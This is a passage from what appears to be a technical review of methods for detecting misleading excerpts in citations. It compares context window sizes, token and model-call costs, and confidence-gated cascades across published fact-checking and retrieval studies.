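| Full sentence | 0.3 million | 72 | 4,000 |
| Two sentences either side | 1.2 million | 45 | 27,000 |
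| Section | 8.5 million | 27 | 315,000 |
| Whole document | 70 million | 22 | 3.2 million |

A publisher of medical guidelines might pay for the last step when a publisher of film reviews would not.

### Counting the cost

These figures cover only the source text. A full account also includes the local check, the instructions and claim sent with every model call, and any text the model writes before its verdict, which can be long if it reasons first.

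Counting model calls rather than tokens can change which method appears to use less compute. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, describe HallDetect, which looks for unsupported claims in AI-written text. It divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 chunks and compares each claim with all 31. They point out that this takes at most 31 model calls per claim "regardless of document length". But each of the five divisions covers the whole source, so the number of tokens still grows with its length, unless the model truncates long chunks. Without truncation, an 8,000-token document would require processing 40,000 source tokens per claim.

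*Fast and Accurate Factual Inconsistency Detection Over Long Documents* (Lattimer, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a search method with a similar trade-off. To find the line of a television script that best supports a sentence, the method splits the script in two, scores both halves, keeps the higher-scoring one and repeats. The average script in the paper's test has 309 lines, so the search takes about 18 calls instead of 309. But it reads the whole script in the first round, half in the second, a quarter in the third and so on, which adds up to about twice the tokens of a single pass.

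Comparing token counts is fair only within one model. HallDetect's checking model has 435 million parameters, about a twentieth the size of the model that extracts the claims, so it uses much less compute per token.

Savings in money and time can also differ. *InFi-Check* (2026) reports that its fact-checking models cost between a third and a sixth as much as closed commercial ones, but on long documents they took 34 to 38 seconds per case, compared with about 50 seconds for the commercial models. The cost comparison uses GPU time for the paper's own models and providers' prices for the others, so the ratio will change whenever a provider changes its prices.

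Published dollar costs are hard to reuse once prices change. In *MiniCheck* (2024), checking about 13,000 claims cost $107 with GPT-4 and $0.24 with a small specialised model run at $0.80 per GPU-hour. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported claims, was 75.3% for GPT-4 and 74.7% for the small model. Evaluators should report token and call counts alongside the price, date, model and hardware, so that someone planning an audit later can estimate the cost at current prices.

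A detector that retrieves passages must first index the source, usually with a smaller model. It indexes each source only once, so the indexing compute per excerpt falls as more excerpts come from the same source.

Checks on excerpts from the same source can also reuse the processed source text. Ten separate checks against an 8,000-token report take 80,000 tokens, but some providers cache recently processed text and charge less to reuse it if the prompt begins with the same text. The source should therefore come before the claim in the prompt. Evaluators should list fresh and cached tokens separately, because an editor who submits one excerpt a week will save nothing from caching.

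Another way to share the reading is to judge several claims in one call. *MiniCheck* tried this with GPT-4 on dialogue summaries. The cost fell from $16.70 to $6.72, and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on both datasets. The saving mostly disappears when each claim has its own evidence, as when a publisher's excerpts come from thousands of sources.

### Experiments with window size

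In the absence of a benchmark for misleading excerpts, the closest experiments test whether a long document supports a claim.

Lattimer and colleagues tested their system, SCALE, on 52 television scripts, averaging about 6,000 tokens each, and 624 summary sentences. SCALE splits a script into chunks, asks a language model whether each chunk implies a summary sentence, and keeps the highest score. As the chunks grew to about 1,000 tokens, SCALE ran much faster and became much better at ranking supported sentences above unsupported ones. With chunks of under 400 tokens, its scores less accurately reflected the probability that a sentence was supported.

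SCALE reads the whole script at every setting, so larger chunks give each call more context without increasing the total amount of script read. They also reduce the number of calls, from about 61 per sentence with 100-token chunks to about 7 with 1,000-token chunks. The experiment is good evidence on how to divide up a full reading, but not on how much of the script a detector needs to read.

AlignScore, a similar system, uses 350-token chunks. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), it keeps the best chunk's score for each sentence it checks. This suits summaries, since a summary sentence needs support from only one part of the source, but not misleading excerpts, because the quoted passage in the source provides that support. If one chunk ends with "the filter removes lead" and the next begins with "if the water is warm", the first gets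 a high score and the condition doesn't affect the result.

HallDetect partly avoids this problem by subtracting its highest contradiction score from its highest support score. That might catch a missing "not". But a missing hedge or attribution usually leaves the claim open when restored, so no chunk would contradict the claim and the support score would stay high. A detector for misleading excerpts needs to take its verdict from a window that contains both the excerpt and its restoring text.

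Training can improve what a model detects without changing the window. *MiniCheck* trained models on synthetic documents that support a claim only when two sentences are combined, and on real documents with single sentences removed. Without this training data, the best model's balanced accuracy fell from 74.7% to 59.9%.

*Compressing Long Context into Answer-Aligned Memory Embeddings for LLM Inference* (2026) shows that accuracy in question answering levels off once the window contains what the model needs. GPT-2 Large, a small, old model, gave exactly the right answer to 14.0% of questions with a 50-token window, 30.4% with 130 tokens, 35.4% with 200 and 35.5% with 256. The paper suggests that 200 tokens were enough to cover the answer region in most passages. Accuracy would level off at a much larger window in documents where the text that restores an excerpt's meaning is pages away.

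Michel, Attali and Epure (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, varied the window for a different task, identifying who says each line of dialogue in 22 English novels. They compared a system that handles each quotation separately with one that handles all the quotations in a window together. The accuracies here are for quotations whose speaker the narrator doesn't name beside the quotation:

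| Window | Accuracy, separately | Accuracy, together | Seconds per novel, separately | Seconds per novel, together | GPU memory, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 87.8% | 89.9% | 3.28 | 0.68 | 2.5 GB |
| 1,000 tokens | 89.3% | 91.0% | 5.38 | 0.41 | 4.1 GB |
| 2,000 tokens | 89.7% | 92.4% | 10.81 | 0.43 | 9.2 GB |

Quadrupling the window raised accuracy by about two points in both systems. For quotations where the narrator names the speaker beside them, accuracy was already about 99% with 500 tokens. The system that handles quotations together took less time with the longest window than with the shortest, but used nearly four times the memory. An evaluation that reported only running time would have missed that increase.

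The two limits on recall have close parallels here. For about 2% of all quotations, the 2,000-token window contained no usable mention of the right speaker, because the software that links names and pronouns had failed to identify one. The best system got 5.5% of all quotations wrong, so the answer was available for most of its errors.

The two-point gain is for identifying speakers in novels, so it doesn't estimate the gain for detecting misleading excerpts. Every quotation in a novel has a speaker, and the system only has to choose among the people mentioned, whereas a detector has to decide whether the surrounding text changes what the source supports. The result is most relevant to attribution stripping, where the speaker's name may be several paragraphs before the excerpt.

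### Why more context can hurt

Extra text can distract a model from the passage that matters. *Application Of Large Language Models For The Extraction Of Information From Particle Accelerator Technical Documentation* (2025) tested a system that answered questions from retrieved paragraphs. Adding the paragraphs before and after each retrieved paragraph slightly lowered the system's accuracy, especially when it retrieved five paragraphs instead of three. One of the models tested on citation errors also did worse when given the full paper than when given the abstract and ten related sentences.

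Longer passages can also be harder to find. In *Rethinking Chunk Size For Long-Document Retrieval* (2025), increasing the passage length to 512 tokens made searches 10–15% less likely to return the right passage on some datasets, probably because the extra text adds noise. Longer passages helped on datasets whose answers were long and scattered, so the best length for finding a dropped "not" may not suit finding a missing page of background.

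Reading more context can increase or reduce false alarms. More text gives the model more chances to mistake a minor inconsistency for a correction. But it can also show that an excerpt isn't misleading, as in the newspaper article where an engineer on the next page confirms the residents' fears about the bridge.

Repeated checks add a further risk. Suppose a detector checks each excerpt with four windows and flags it if the verdict changes in any of them. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and their mistakes are independent, the combined rate is

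1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%

If a detector runs four checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, and their mistakes are independent, the combined false-alarm rate is about 19%. With 90% recall and a 2% base rate, that would cut precision from 27% to about 9%. The combined rate will be lower in practice because the windows overlap, so the mistakes will often coincide. Keeping the combined rate at 5% with independent mistakes would require a false-alarm rate of about 1.3% per check, and such a strict cut-off would lower recall. HallDetect gives each claim 31 chances to meet a contradicting chunk, and Oukelmoun and colleagues describe its scoring as recall-oriented. Evaluators should measure the false-alarm rate of the complete procedure, since the rate for a single check can greatly understate it.

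### Four ways to add context

Here is how four methods compare on the invented test, at the 2% base rate. The recall figures assume that the check still catches 90% of the cases it sees, and that evaluators have matched the false-alarm rates:

| Method | Source tokens per excerpt | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window (the section) | 1,000 | 72% |
| Retrieval of relevant passages | 1,200, plus indexing | 76.5% |
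| Whole document | 8,000 | 82.8% |
| Stepwise expansion to the whole document | About 9,050 | 82.8% |

A fixed window of context keeps the amount of reading predictable and needs no search, but the detector can't catch a misleading excerpt when the text that would correct it is outside the window. Sections are a sensible unit of context in a report with headings, but less so in a transcript.

**Stepwise expansion** starts with the sentence and widens the window until the verdict changes. This saves tokens on misleading excerpts, many of which need only one or two steps. But the verdict on a harmless excerpt should never change, so the detector goes through all four windows and reads 30 + 150 + 1,000 + 8,000 = 9,180 tokens. With 98% of excerpts harmless, the average is higher than for reading the whole document once. Caching the earlier text would remove only the repetition, so to save more,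 the detector needs a reason to stop reading around harmless excerpts. Stopping at the first change of verdict would also make the false alarm about the bridge permanent, because the detector would never reach the engineer.

**Retrieval** searches the source for passages related to the claim. In the example, the detector reads the two sentences on each side of the excerpt and three retrieved passages of 350 tokens each. The recall of 76.5% assumes the search finds the restoring passage in 20 of the 27 cases where it is further away.

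That may be too generous, because the best version of SCALE's search found the relevant line for only 47% of sentences. At that rate, recall in the example would be about 70%, slightly below the fixed window. The comparison is loose, since SCALE searched for a single supporting line. But restoring text may be harder to find than support, because it can share few words with the claim. For example, "They have yet to produce any evidence" mentions neither the factory nor the river.

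One possible remedy is to include information from the surrounding text when indexing each passage. *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) trained retrieval models to do this, which made them more robust when passages were split so finely that essential information was missing. In *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026), adding context to fixed-length passages changed the average performance of each of four models by between −0.6% and +7.2% when they searched a collection of documents. But when they searched within one book, as a detector would, one model's performance hardly changed and the others' fell by 3%, 35% and 63%. Passages from the same book may become too similar once each includes its surroundings.

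**Reading the whole document** avoids search errors, so detection depends only on what the model notices. It is the simplest choice for short sources, and for long ones if many excerpts share a cached copy.

### Summary measures and their faults

A single number makes detectors easier to rank, and the area under the curve is a common choice. It depends on how evaluators scale the cost axis. Suppose a second detector is better with short windows and worse with the whole document:

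| | 30 tokens | 150 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 36% | 58.5% | 72% | 82.8% |
| Second detector | 39% | 63% | 75% | 75% |

When the amount of text read is plotted on a linear scale, the first detector has the higher average recall across the curve, 75.7% against 74.0%. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of the amount read takes up the same width, the second detector is ahead, 66.0% to 64.6%. Almost 90% of the linear scale's width covers the range between reading the section and reading the whole document, which may not interest someone who can't read that much.

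Recall at a stated budget and the budget needed to reach a stated recall are both easier to interpret. But the second is undefined if no window reaches the target, as with a target of 85% here. Evaluators should also publish the individual points with confidence intervals. A recall of 72% on 100 excerpts has a 95% interval of about 62% to 81%. Since every window is tested on the same excerpts, it also helps to report how many the detector newly catches and newly misses each time the window grows.

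Some measures combine recall and effort in one score. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024), which addresses when to stop searching a document collection, uses a loss with one term for missed documents and another for effort. The loss has fixed constants that allow for a reasonable amount of extra work. The weakness of such a score is that its constants fix the value of a missed item, even though that value differs between publishers.

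### Recall and effort in document review

Lawyers who must find every relevant email and medical researchers who must find every relevant trial have long had to weigh recall against effort. The Total Recall Track, run in 2015 and 2016 at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), tested programs for this kind of search. In *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview*, Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017) compare the programs using gain curves, which plot recall against the number of documents submitted for review.

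They also report recall at fixed levels of effort that depend on how much there is to find. If R is the number of relevant documents, the effort allowed is

aR + b

where a is 1, 2 or 4, and b is 0, 100 or 1,000. The first term allows for some irrelevant documents for each relevant one, and the second for a fixed overhead. For misleading excerpts, a detector could rank everything in an audit by the fall in estimated support. With R = 200, a = 2 and b = 100, evaluators would report the share of misleading excerpts among the top 500. That would measure the editor's work, which a count of tokens leaves out.

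A gain curve doesn't show when to stop, so the 2016 participants also had to declare when they thought further effort would be disproportionate. On the main collection, the automatic systems based on the organisers' own program had found about 95% of the relevant documents by that point, and the teams using manual methods about 75%. Anyone submitting a detector with several possible windows should likewise have to choose, before scoring, the one they would use in practice.

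Gain curves can also leave out running time and some of the reading. One team's results were similar to those of the organisers' program, but its system took more than a week on a collection that the program finished in several hours. Some manual teams read documents without submitting them, so their curves understate how much they read.

An average over sources could also mislead if a few documents contain only one or two misleading excerpts each. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (2015) describes a similar case. An automatic method needed less effort than one team to reach 60% recall on the vast majority of topics, yet the team seemed faster on average. A few topics with very few relevant documents had distorted the average, and the team had also reordered its results after the review.

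The clearest demonstration that the unit matters comes from Zhang, Cormack and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Sentence-Level Relevance Feedback for High-Recall Information Retrieval*. They simulated reviewers who judged either full documents or one selected sentence from each. After R judgements, recall was 55% with documents and 54% with sentences. After reading R sentences, it was 24% with documents and still 54% with sentences. They combine the two counts as

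E = (1 − λ) × judgements + λ × sentences read

and vary λ from 0 to 1. Single sentences came out ahead once λ reached 0.05, the smallest value above zero that they tried. Evaluators of detectors could combine model calls and tokens in the same way, and check whether the ranking of methods depends on the weight.

The advice to read one sentence from each document doesn't apply to detecting misleading excerpts. A single sentence is often enough to show that a document is relevant, but the sentence that best matches a claim may be the one that someone has quoted misleadingly.

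## Expanding context only when the local check is unsure

In an ordinary audit, most of the extra reading goes on harmless excerpts. A detector could avoid much of it if it knew, before opening the source, which excerpts needed a closer look. A cascade attempts this by running a cheap check on every excerpt and a costlier one on only some of them. In the usual design, the cheap check's own confidence decides which excerpts go further:

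1. Run the local check on the claim and the excerpt.
2. Read the check's confidence in its verdict, such as a 97% probability that the excerpt supports the claim.
3. If the confidence is above a threshold, say 90%, accept the verdict and stop.
4. Otherwise, add context from the source, run the check again and compare the two verdicts.

Suppose someone cites a water company's report as evidence that its filter removes lead. The local check gives the excerpt "the filter removes lead" a 97% probability of supporting the claim, so the excerpt passes without the detector opening the report. The check gives "the filter performed well on metals" only 70%, so the detector reads the report and checks again. If the local check gives "not supported" a high probability, the detector also stops and counts the excerpt as an ordinary bad citation. The detector can therefore flag an excerpt as misleading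 only if the local check is inconclusive and the detector reads the report.

### What a cascade costs and what it can catch

The escalation share is the fraction of excerpts that reach the fourth step. It largely determines the average cost per excerpt:

expected cost = local cost + escalation share × expansion cost

If the local check takes 100 tokens, the check with context takes 6,000 and the cascade escalates 30% of excerpts, the expected cost is

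100 + 0.3 × 6,000 = 1,900 tokens

Expanding every time would use 100 + 6,000 = 6,100 tokens. The cascade uses 700 tokens on average when it escalates 10% of cases, and 3,700 when it escalates 60%.

The expansion cost in this formula is the average for the excerpts that the cascade escalates. If the local check is most often unsure about excerpts from long technical reports, an estimate based on typical documents will be too low.

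Recall depends on a different share:

recall = share of misleading excerpts escalated × recall of the check with context

If the cascade escalates half of the misleading excerpts, and the check with context catches 80% of those, recall is 40%. Recall can't be inferred from the overall escalation share, because a cascade that escalates 30% of all excerpts could be escalating nearly all the misleading ones or hardly any. It could miss most of them because a misleading excerpt may support its claim so clearly that the local check is confident.

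### Stronger models and longer texts

Some cascades send doubtful cases to a stronger model that sees the same evidence, and others fetch more text. Only more text can expose a misleading excerpt, because the excerpt supports its claim when read alone.

Most published savings figures come from cascades that switch models, and they don't carry over to cascades that fetch more text. In a cascade that switches models, the cheap model has all the evidence and can catch many faults itself, so the claims it doesn't escalate still get a reasonable check. In a cascade that fetches text, the first check hasn't seen the surrounding context, so any misleading excerpt that doesn't trigger a fetch is missed.

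### Sending doubtful claims to GPT-6 Astra

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) gives an unusually thorough account of a cascade that switches models. The cheap model is TypeSafe's Jev, which picks an answer from a fixed list and attaches a probability without writing any text. The strong model is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Both judged whether a document supported each of 495 claims, 45 from each of 11 datasets. Human annotators had labelled 198 of the claims unsupported.

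Both Do Rosario and Atef work for CustomGPT.ai, which Do Rosario founded and which sells claim verification, so they have a commercial interest in cheap checks. They released their predictions and code, and several of their results count against the cascade.

| System | Share sent to Astra | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims approved | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 0% | 73.27% | 23.23% | $0.05 |
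| Cascade | 29.9% | 74.10% | 19.22% | $2.92 |
| Astra alone | 100% | 73.83% | 14.14% | $8.93 |
| Perfect routing | 20.2% | 82.91% | 12.12% | $1.60 |

The cascade cost about a third as much as Astra. Its balanced accuracy, averaged over the 11 datasets, was 0.27 points higher, but the 95% interval runs from 3.85 points lower to 4.15 points higher. That interval is too wide to establish which is more accurate, or that they are equally accurate.

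The cascade also approved 19.22% of the unsupported claims, about a third more than Astra's 14.14%. The 95% interval for this difference excludes zero, but after correction for multiple tests the p-value is 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The cascade cost 61 times as much as Jev alone and was 0.83 points more accurate, about the same as the difference between two runs of Jev on the same claims. The cascade approved fewer unsupported claims, but the evidence for that improvement is also marginal.

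The cost formula predicts $2.72 per thousand claims for this cascade, using Astra's average price. The actual figure is $2.92 because the claims Jev was unsure about cost more than average to send to Astra, presumably because their evidence was longer. Both figures are estimates from token counts and list prices. Do Rosario and Atef combined stored verdicts from the two models instead of running a live cascade, so the estimates leave out retries and other overhead.

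To test whether Jev's confidence helped in choosing which claims to escalate, Do Rosario and Atef also sent claims to Astra at random. Sending 30.9% of claims this way cost $2.81 per thousand, with an accuracy of 73.36%. That is 0.47 points below Astra, with an interval from 5.44 points below to 4.41 above, so the test can't distinguish random escalation from Astra on accuracy either. The saving came from sending Astra fewer claims, regardless of how they were chosen.

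Escalating by confidence beat escalating at random at all six shares tested, by 0.65 to 2.51 points, but only one of these results fell outside the range of the random draws. The difference in unsupported claims approved also looks small, at two or three out of 198. Averaging the two models' rates suggests that random escalation at a 30.9% share would approve about 20.4% of the unsupported claims, while the confidence rule approved 19.2% at the same share.

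The result is weak partly because Jev's probabilities separate supported from unsupported claims better than they separate its correct verdicts from its errors. Jev assigns a supported claim a higher probability of support than an unsupported one about 87% of the time, but its confidence is higher for a correct verdict than for an error only about 72% of the time, where chance would be 50%. A cascade needs to distinguish correct verdicts from errors to decide which claims to send to Astra. Perfect routing, which sends Astra exactly the claims that Jev gets wrong, shows how much accuracy a better signal could add.

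To choose the threshold, do Rosario and Atef divided the claims into five parts, found the threshold that worked best on four of them and applied it to the fifth. They did this for each part in turn, so that every claim was scored with a threshold chosen without it, and repeated the procedure with 200 different divisions. When they instead chose the threshold on the same claims they scored, accuracy rose from 74.10% to 75.82% and the cost fell to $1.62. The extra 1.72 points came entirely from fitting the threshold to the test claims. In an earlier article, do Rosario had relied on that inflated result, which the paper corrects.

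The best threshold was also unstable. Of 1,000 choices, 669 were a threshold that escalates 17.2% of claims and 253 were one that escalates 64.8%. The 29.9% in the table is an average over these and a few others, so no single threshold in the study would produce it.

Both models always received the same evidence, so the cascade never expanded context. The study is good evidence on how to test a cascade, but the accuracy and savings it reports don't predict how well a cascade would find misleading excerpts.

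### Accepting only very confident support

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter cascade to evaluate deep research agents, programs that search the web and write long reports. For each claim in a report, the evaluator divides the sources into chunks of 15 sentences and retrieves up to five chunks. A small entailment model then checks the claim. If it outputs "supported" with confidence above 0.99, the evaluator accepts the result. All other claims, including every one labeled "not supported", go to a much larger language model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

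They tested this rule on claims from two fact-checking datasets:

| | FEVER | SciFact-Open |
|---|---|---|
| Claims tested | 659 | 279 |
| Accepted from the small model | 261 | 111 |
| Accuracy on accepted claims | 98.47% | 90.09% |
| Accuracy of the cascade overall | 94.02% | 86.23% |
| Accuracy of the large model alone | 93.33% | 85.87% |

The large model had about 40% fewer claims to judge, with no loss of accuracy. The slight accuracy gains, about five claims on FEVER and one on SciFact-Open, could easily be chance. The FEVER result may also overstate the small model's accuracy, since that model had trained on FEVER data. SciFact-Open probably better reflects performance on unfamiliar material, and about one in ten of the accepted verdicts there was wrong.

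The high threshold of 0.99 mattered because the small model's accuracy on FEVER was 86% when its confidence was between 0.95 and 0.99, and 68% when it was between 0.90 and 0.95. Zhan and colleagues justify the threshold with these same results and report no random control, so the savings might be smaller or the errors more common on other data.

Their evaluator does expand the evidence, but only when the documents cited for a claim don't support it. It then searches all the documents that the agent retrieved, to find out whether the agent invented the claim or cited the wrong source. The extra text can show that a failed claim has support, whereas a misleading-excerpt detector needs extra text to find problems in claims that passed. A misleading excerpt passes the local check, so a detector that copied this rule would never expand the cases it was looking for.

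### Searching only when the evidence seems insufficient

Systems that search for more evidence come closer to context expansion. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which a language model judges whether a claim is true. The model gives a verdict if it is confident. Otherwise, it writes a web search query, reads the results and decides again, up to a fixed number of searches.

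Xie and colleagues chose their settings on one dataset and tested on three others, with 559 claims in total. Using GPT-4o-mini, FIRE cost $0.34 for the whole test, of which $0.14 was for the model and $0.20 for searches. SAFE, an earlier system that makes a fixed number of searches per claim, cost $3.36 with the same model. These are the results for finding false claims:

| Dataset | FIRE: recall, F1 | SAFE: recall, F1 | FIRE without searching: recall, F1 |
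|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool-QA | 59%, 0.59 | 79%, 0.67 | 48%, 0.49 |
| FELM-WK | 44%, 0.53 | 44%, 0.51 | 36%, 0.48 |
| BingCheck | 67%, 0.70 | 69%, 0.64 | 57%, 0.63 |

On two of the datasets, FIRE did about as well as SAFE or slightly better at a tenth of the cost. On FacTool-QA, it missed many more false claims than SAFE did. Xie and colleagues suggest that this dataset depends more on rare knowledge, so a model that relies on its memory would be more likely to make mistakes.

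FIRE saves money largely because models already know a lot about the world. With the larger GPT-4o, a version of FIRE that never searched had a slightly higher F1 on false claims than the full system on both FELM-WK and BingCheck. A detector of misleading excerpts can't skip reading in this way, because even a model that knows a lot about water filters has to read the company's report to learn what the report concludes.

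The model's confidence also depended on the instructions. When Xie and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini not to write out its reasoning, it was confident less often and searched more, which raised the search cost from $0.20 to $0.59. A small prompt change can therefore alter the share of cases a cascade escalates, even when the threshold stays the same.

In a separate trial on the development data, Xie and colleagues required at least one search for every claim. Recall on false claims rose from 74% to 78%, but the share of true claims that the system called false also rose, from 16% to 19%. The search cost nearly doubled, from $0.44 to $0.83. They decided against the requirement because overall performance hadn't improved, though someone who cared mainly about recall might have adopted it.

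**Estimating whether a search will help.** Dong, Li and colleagues (2027), in *Stop or Clarify?*, argue that uncertainty alone is a poor reason to search, because more evidence won't settle every doubtful case. Their method, SEAC, calculates

score = u + g − c

where u is the estimated risk of accepting the current verdict, g is the estimated benefit of another search and c is a fixed cost of 0.10. The method searches if the score is above 0.56. To estimate g, it looks up the 20 most similar cases in which it has already searched, and averages how far the risk fell and the evidence improved. It doesn't need to know the right answers.

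Suppose two claims both have a risk of 0.6. If searches in similar cases had an average benefit of 0.2, the score is 0.7 and SEAC searches. If the average benefit was −0.1, the score is 0.4 and SEAC stops, even though the risk is the same.

| Dataset | SEAC accuracy | Best competing method | Extra searches per claim | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 71.3% | 66.7% | 1.00 | 820 |
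| LIAR | 65.4% | 63.3% | 1.00 | 890 |
| FEVER | 64.0% | 60.9% | 0.64 | 750 |

Each claim took about two language-model calls and between 2.4 and 2.8 seconds. The gains on LIAR and FEVER are statistically significant, but the gain on SciFact, with only 300 claims, is not.

The extra-search column makes these results weaker evidence for selective expansion. On LIAR, SEAC could make at most one extra search per claim, so its average of 1.00 means it searched every time. It also averaged one extra search per claim on SciFact. FEVER was the only dataset where it skipped the extra search for a good share of claims, about 36%.

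It is also hard to tell how much of the accuracy came from searching. On SciFact, one variant of SEAC made no extra searches and scored 71.0%, while another variant, in which searching was switched off in a different way, scored 34.0%. Dong and colleagues caution that other steps in their system can change a verdict, so these variants don't isolate the effect of the searches.

Checking again can also introduce errors. Dong and colleagues found that extra searches on SciFact corrected 52 wrong verdicts but made 18 right ones wrong. They also tested an adaptation of FIRE, which scored 37.0% on SciFact, but it used the same small verification model as the other methods in their comparison, so the score is weak evidence of how well the original system performs.

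### How to test a cascade fairly

Evaluators can test many cascades without building them by running both the local check and the check with context on every test excerpt and storing the verdicts. They can then calculate which misleading excerpts any escalation rule would have caught and what it would have cost. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (2026), a paper on question answering, uses stored results this way to construct a random control and a perfect-routing bound without further model calls.

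In this invented test, 2% of excerpts are misleading, and the check with context has 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. The confidence rule escalates 30% of all excerpts, including 40% of the misleading ones:

| Rule | Excerpts expanded | Recall | False-alarm rate | Tokens per excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never expand | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100 |
| Expand at random | 30% | 24% | 1.5% | 1,900 |
| Expand when unsure | 30% | 32% | 1.5% | 1,900 |
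| Always expand | 100% | 80% | 5% | 6,100 |
| Perfect routing | 1.6% | 80% | 0% | 196 |

Evaluators should choose the threshold on data other than the test data. They can use a separate development set, as Xie and colleagues did, or repeated divisions of the data, as Do Rosario and Atef did. They should also choose the threshold to optimise the measure that matters for their use. Do Rosario and Atef's procedure maximised balanced accuracy. If it had minimised the share of unsupported claims approved, it would have escalated 64.8% of claims and approved 13.6% of the unsupported ones, about the same as Astra, at $6.43 per thousand claims. When misleading excerpts are rare, maximising plain accuracy might produce a threshold that never expands the context.

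**The evaluation should include a random control that escalates the same share of excerpts.** In the table, escalating by confidence gives eight points more recall than escalating at random. If there were no difference, the local check's confidence would be no help in choosing which excerpts to expand. Random escalation did fairly well in the Jev study because the cheap model could catch most unsupported claims on its own. With misleading excerpts, random escalation's recall falls in proportion as fewer excerpts are escalated.

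A test of the cascade should include a row for always expanding the context. Without that row, a 69% saving in tokens would look impressive because readers couldn't see that recall had fallen from 80% to 32%. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that always expands the context when checking AI-written answers. It compares each claim with short overlapping chunks of the source text, then with the full text, even if a chunk already seemed to support the claim. The chunk results only suggest where to look.

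Yu and colleagues found that most of their system's improvement came from the chunks, while the full-text check helped more on some datasets than others. Expansion could still be important for excerpts, because a local check on an excerpt covers a sentence or less, whereas the chunks in their system together cover the whole text.

Benchmarks should report the perfect-routing bound, which shows how much a better escalation rule could improve results without changing either check. The bound can be higher than the result of always expanding, because extra text sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025) gives an example from question answering with a small Llama model. On TriviaQA, accuracy was 63.6% without retrieved text, 61.0% with it every time, and 73.6% with perfect routing.

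Perfect routing retrieved text for only 36% of those questions. But it first tried to answer each question without retrieved text, so it averaged 1.4 model calls per question, compared with one for always retrieving. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) reports that methods based on the model's uncertainty beat always retrieving on accuracy and efficiency in similar tests, though they fell short of perfect routing. As with FIRE, these results depend partly on what the models already know.

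Evaluators of excerpt detectors should also compare the cascade with a uniform window that uses the same average number of tokens. The confidence rule in the invented test uses an average of 1,900 tokens per excerpt, enough to run the local check and then read about 1,800 tokens around every excerpt. That shorter window is one point on the recall-cost curve, and it could catch far more than 32% of the misleading excerpts if much of the restoring text is close to the excerpt. A cascade is worth its added complexity only if it catches more misleading excerpts than a uniform window with the same token use and false-alarm rate.

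## When local confidence is the wrong signal

A cascade needs a rule, often called a gate, for choosing which excerpts get more context. The case against using the local check's confidence as the gate has three steps:

1. A misleading excerpt supports its claim when someone reads it alone.
2. A good local check will therefore be confident that the excerpt supports the claim.
3. A gate that expands context only when the check is unsure will therefore let the excerpt pass.

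In the earlier example, the local check correctly gives "the filter removes lead" a 97% probability of supporting the claim, because those words do support it, even if the report continues "if the water is warm". Low confidence can help a gate find a check's mistakes, but there is no mistake to find here. A better check may even make the cascade worse, because it will assign high confidence to more of the excerpts that plainly support their claims, including the misleading ones.

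Training the check to predict whether the whole source supports the claim doesn't solve the problem. If 2% of excerpts that look like this one are misleading, the ideal prediction from the excerpt alone is 98% for all of them. A 90% threshold would escalate none of them, and a 99% threshold would escalate them all.

### How far the argument holds

By definition, a misleading excerpt supports its claim when read alone, but people don't always agree that it does. In the earlier drug example, two of the five annotators didn't think the excerpt supported the claim, and a check could reasonably have low confidence too. A confidence gate will therefore tend to work best on disputed excerpts and worst on those that would mislead everyone.

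In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, Van Buuren (2026) tested whether GPT-4o-mini stays confident when part of a passage is missing, cutting short passages to several lengths and asking each question ten times. Confidence was the share of the ten answers that matched the most common one. On 148 questions whose answers depended heavily on the passage, accuracy fell to 5% as the text was removed, while confidence was still 52%.

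Without the passage, the model consistently gave the same wrong answer on 10.2% of the full sample of 400 questions. For example, it took "AFC" to refer to Asian football when the passage was about American football. These cases most resemble misleading excerpts, because nothing indicates that the answer may be wrong.

Van Buuren recommends entropy, which measures how widely the answers are spread and tracked the loss of accuracy better:

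H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of the ten samples that gave each answer. When only two answers are possible, entropy and confidence give the same ranking of cases from most to least certain, so switching to entropy wouldn't help a check that returns only "supported" or "not supported".

Other studies found that confidence can respond poorly to missing or conflicting evidence. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that cutting the video frames from 18 to 6 changed a model's confidence by less than 6%. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), confidence fell when information was missing, but the model didn't respond appropriately to conflicting evidence.

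Giving a model some text may even be worse than giving it none. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it. Overall performance improved with the text, but the models abstained less often in cases where they should have. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that wrong answers rose from 10.2% without context to 66.1% with insufficient context.

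None of these experiments used misleading excerpts. The closest result may be Setiawan's finding, as reported in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), that telling small models to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading.

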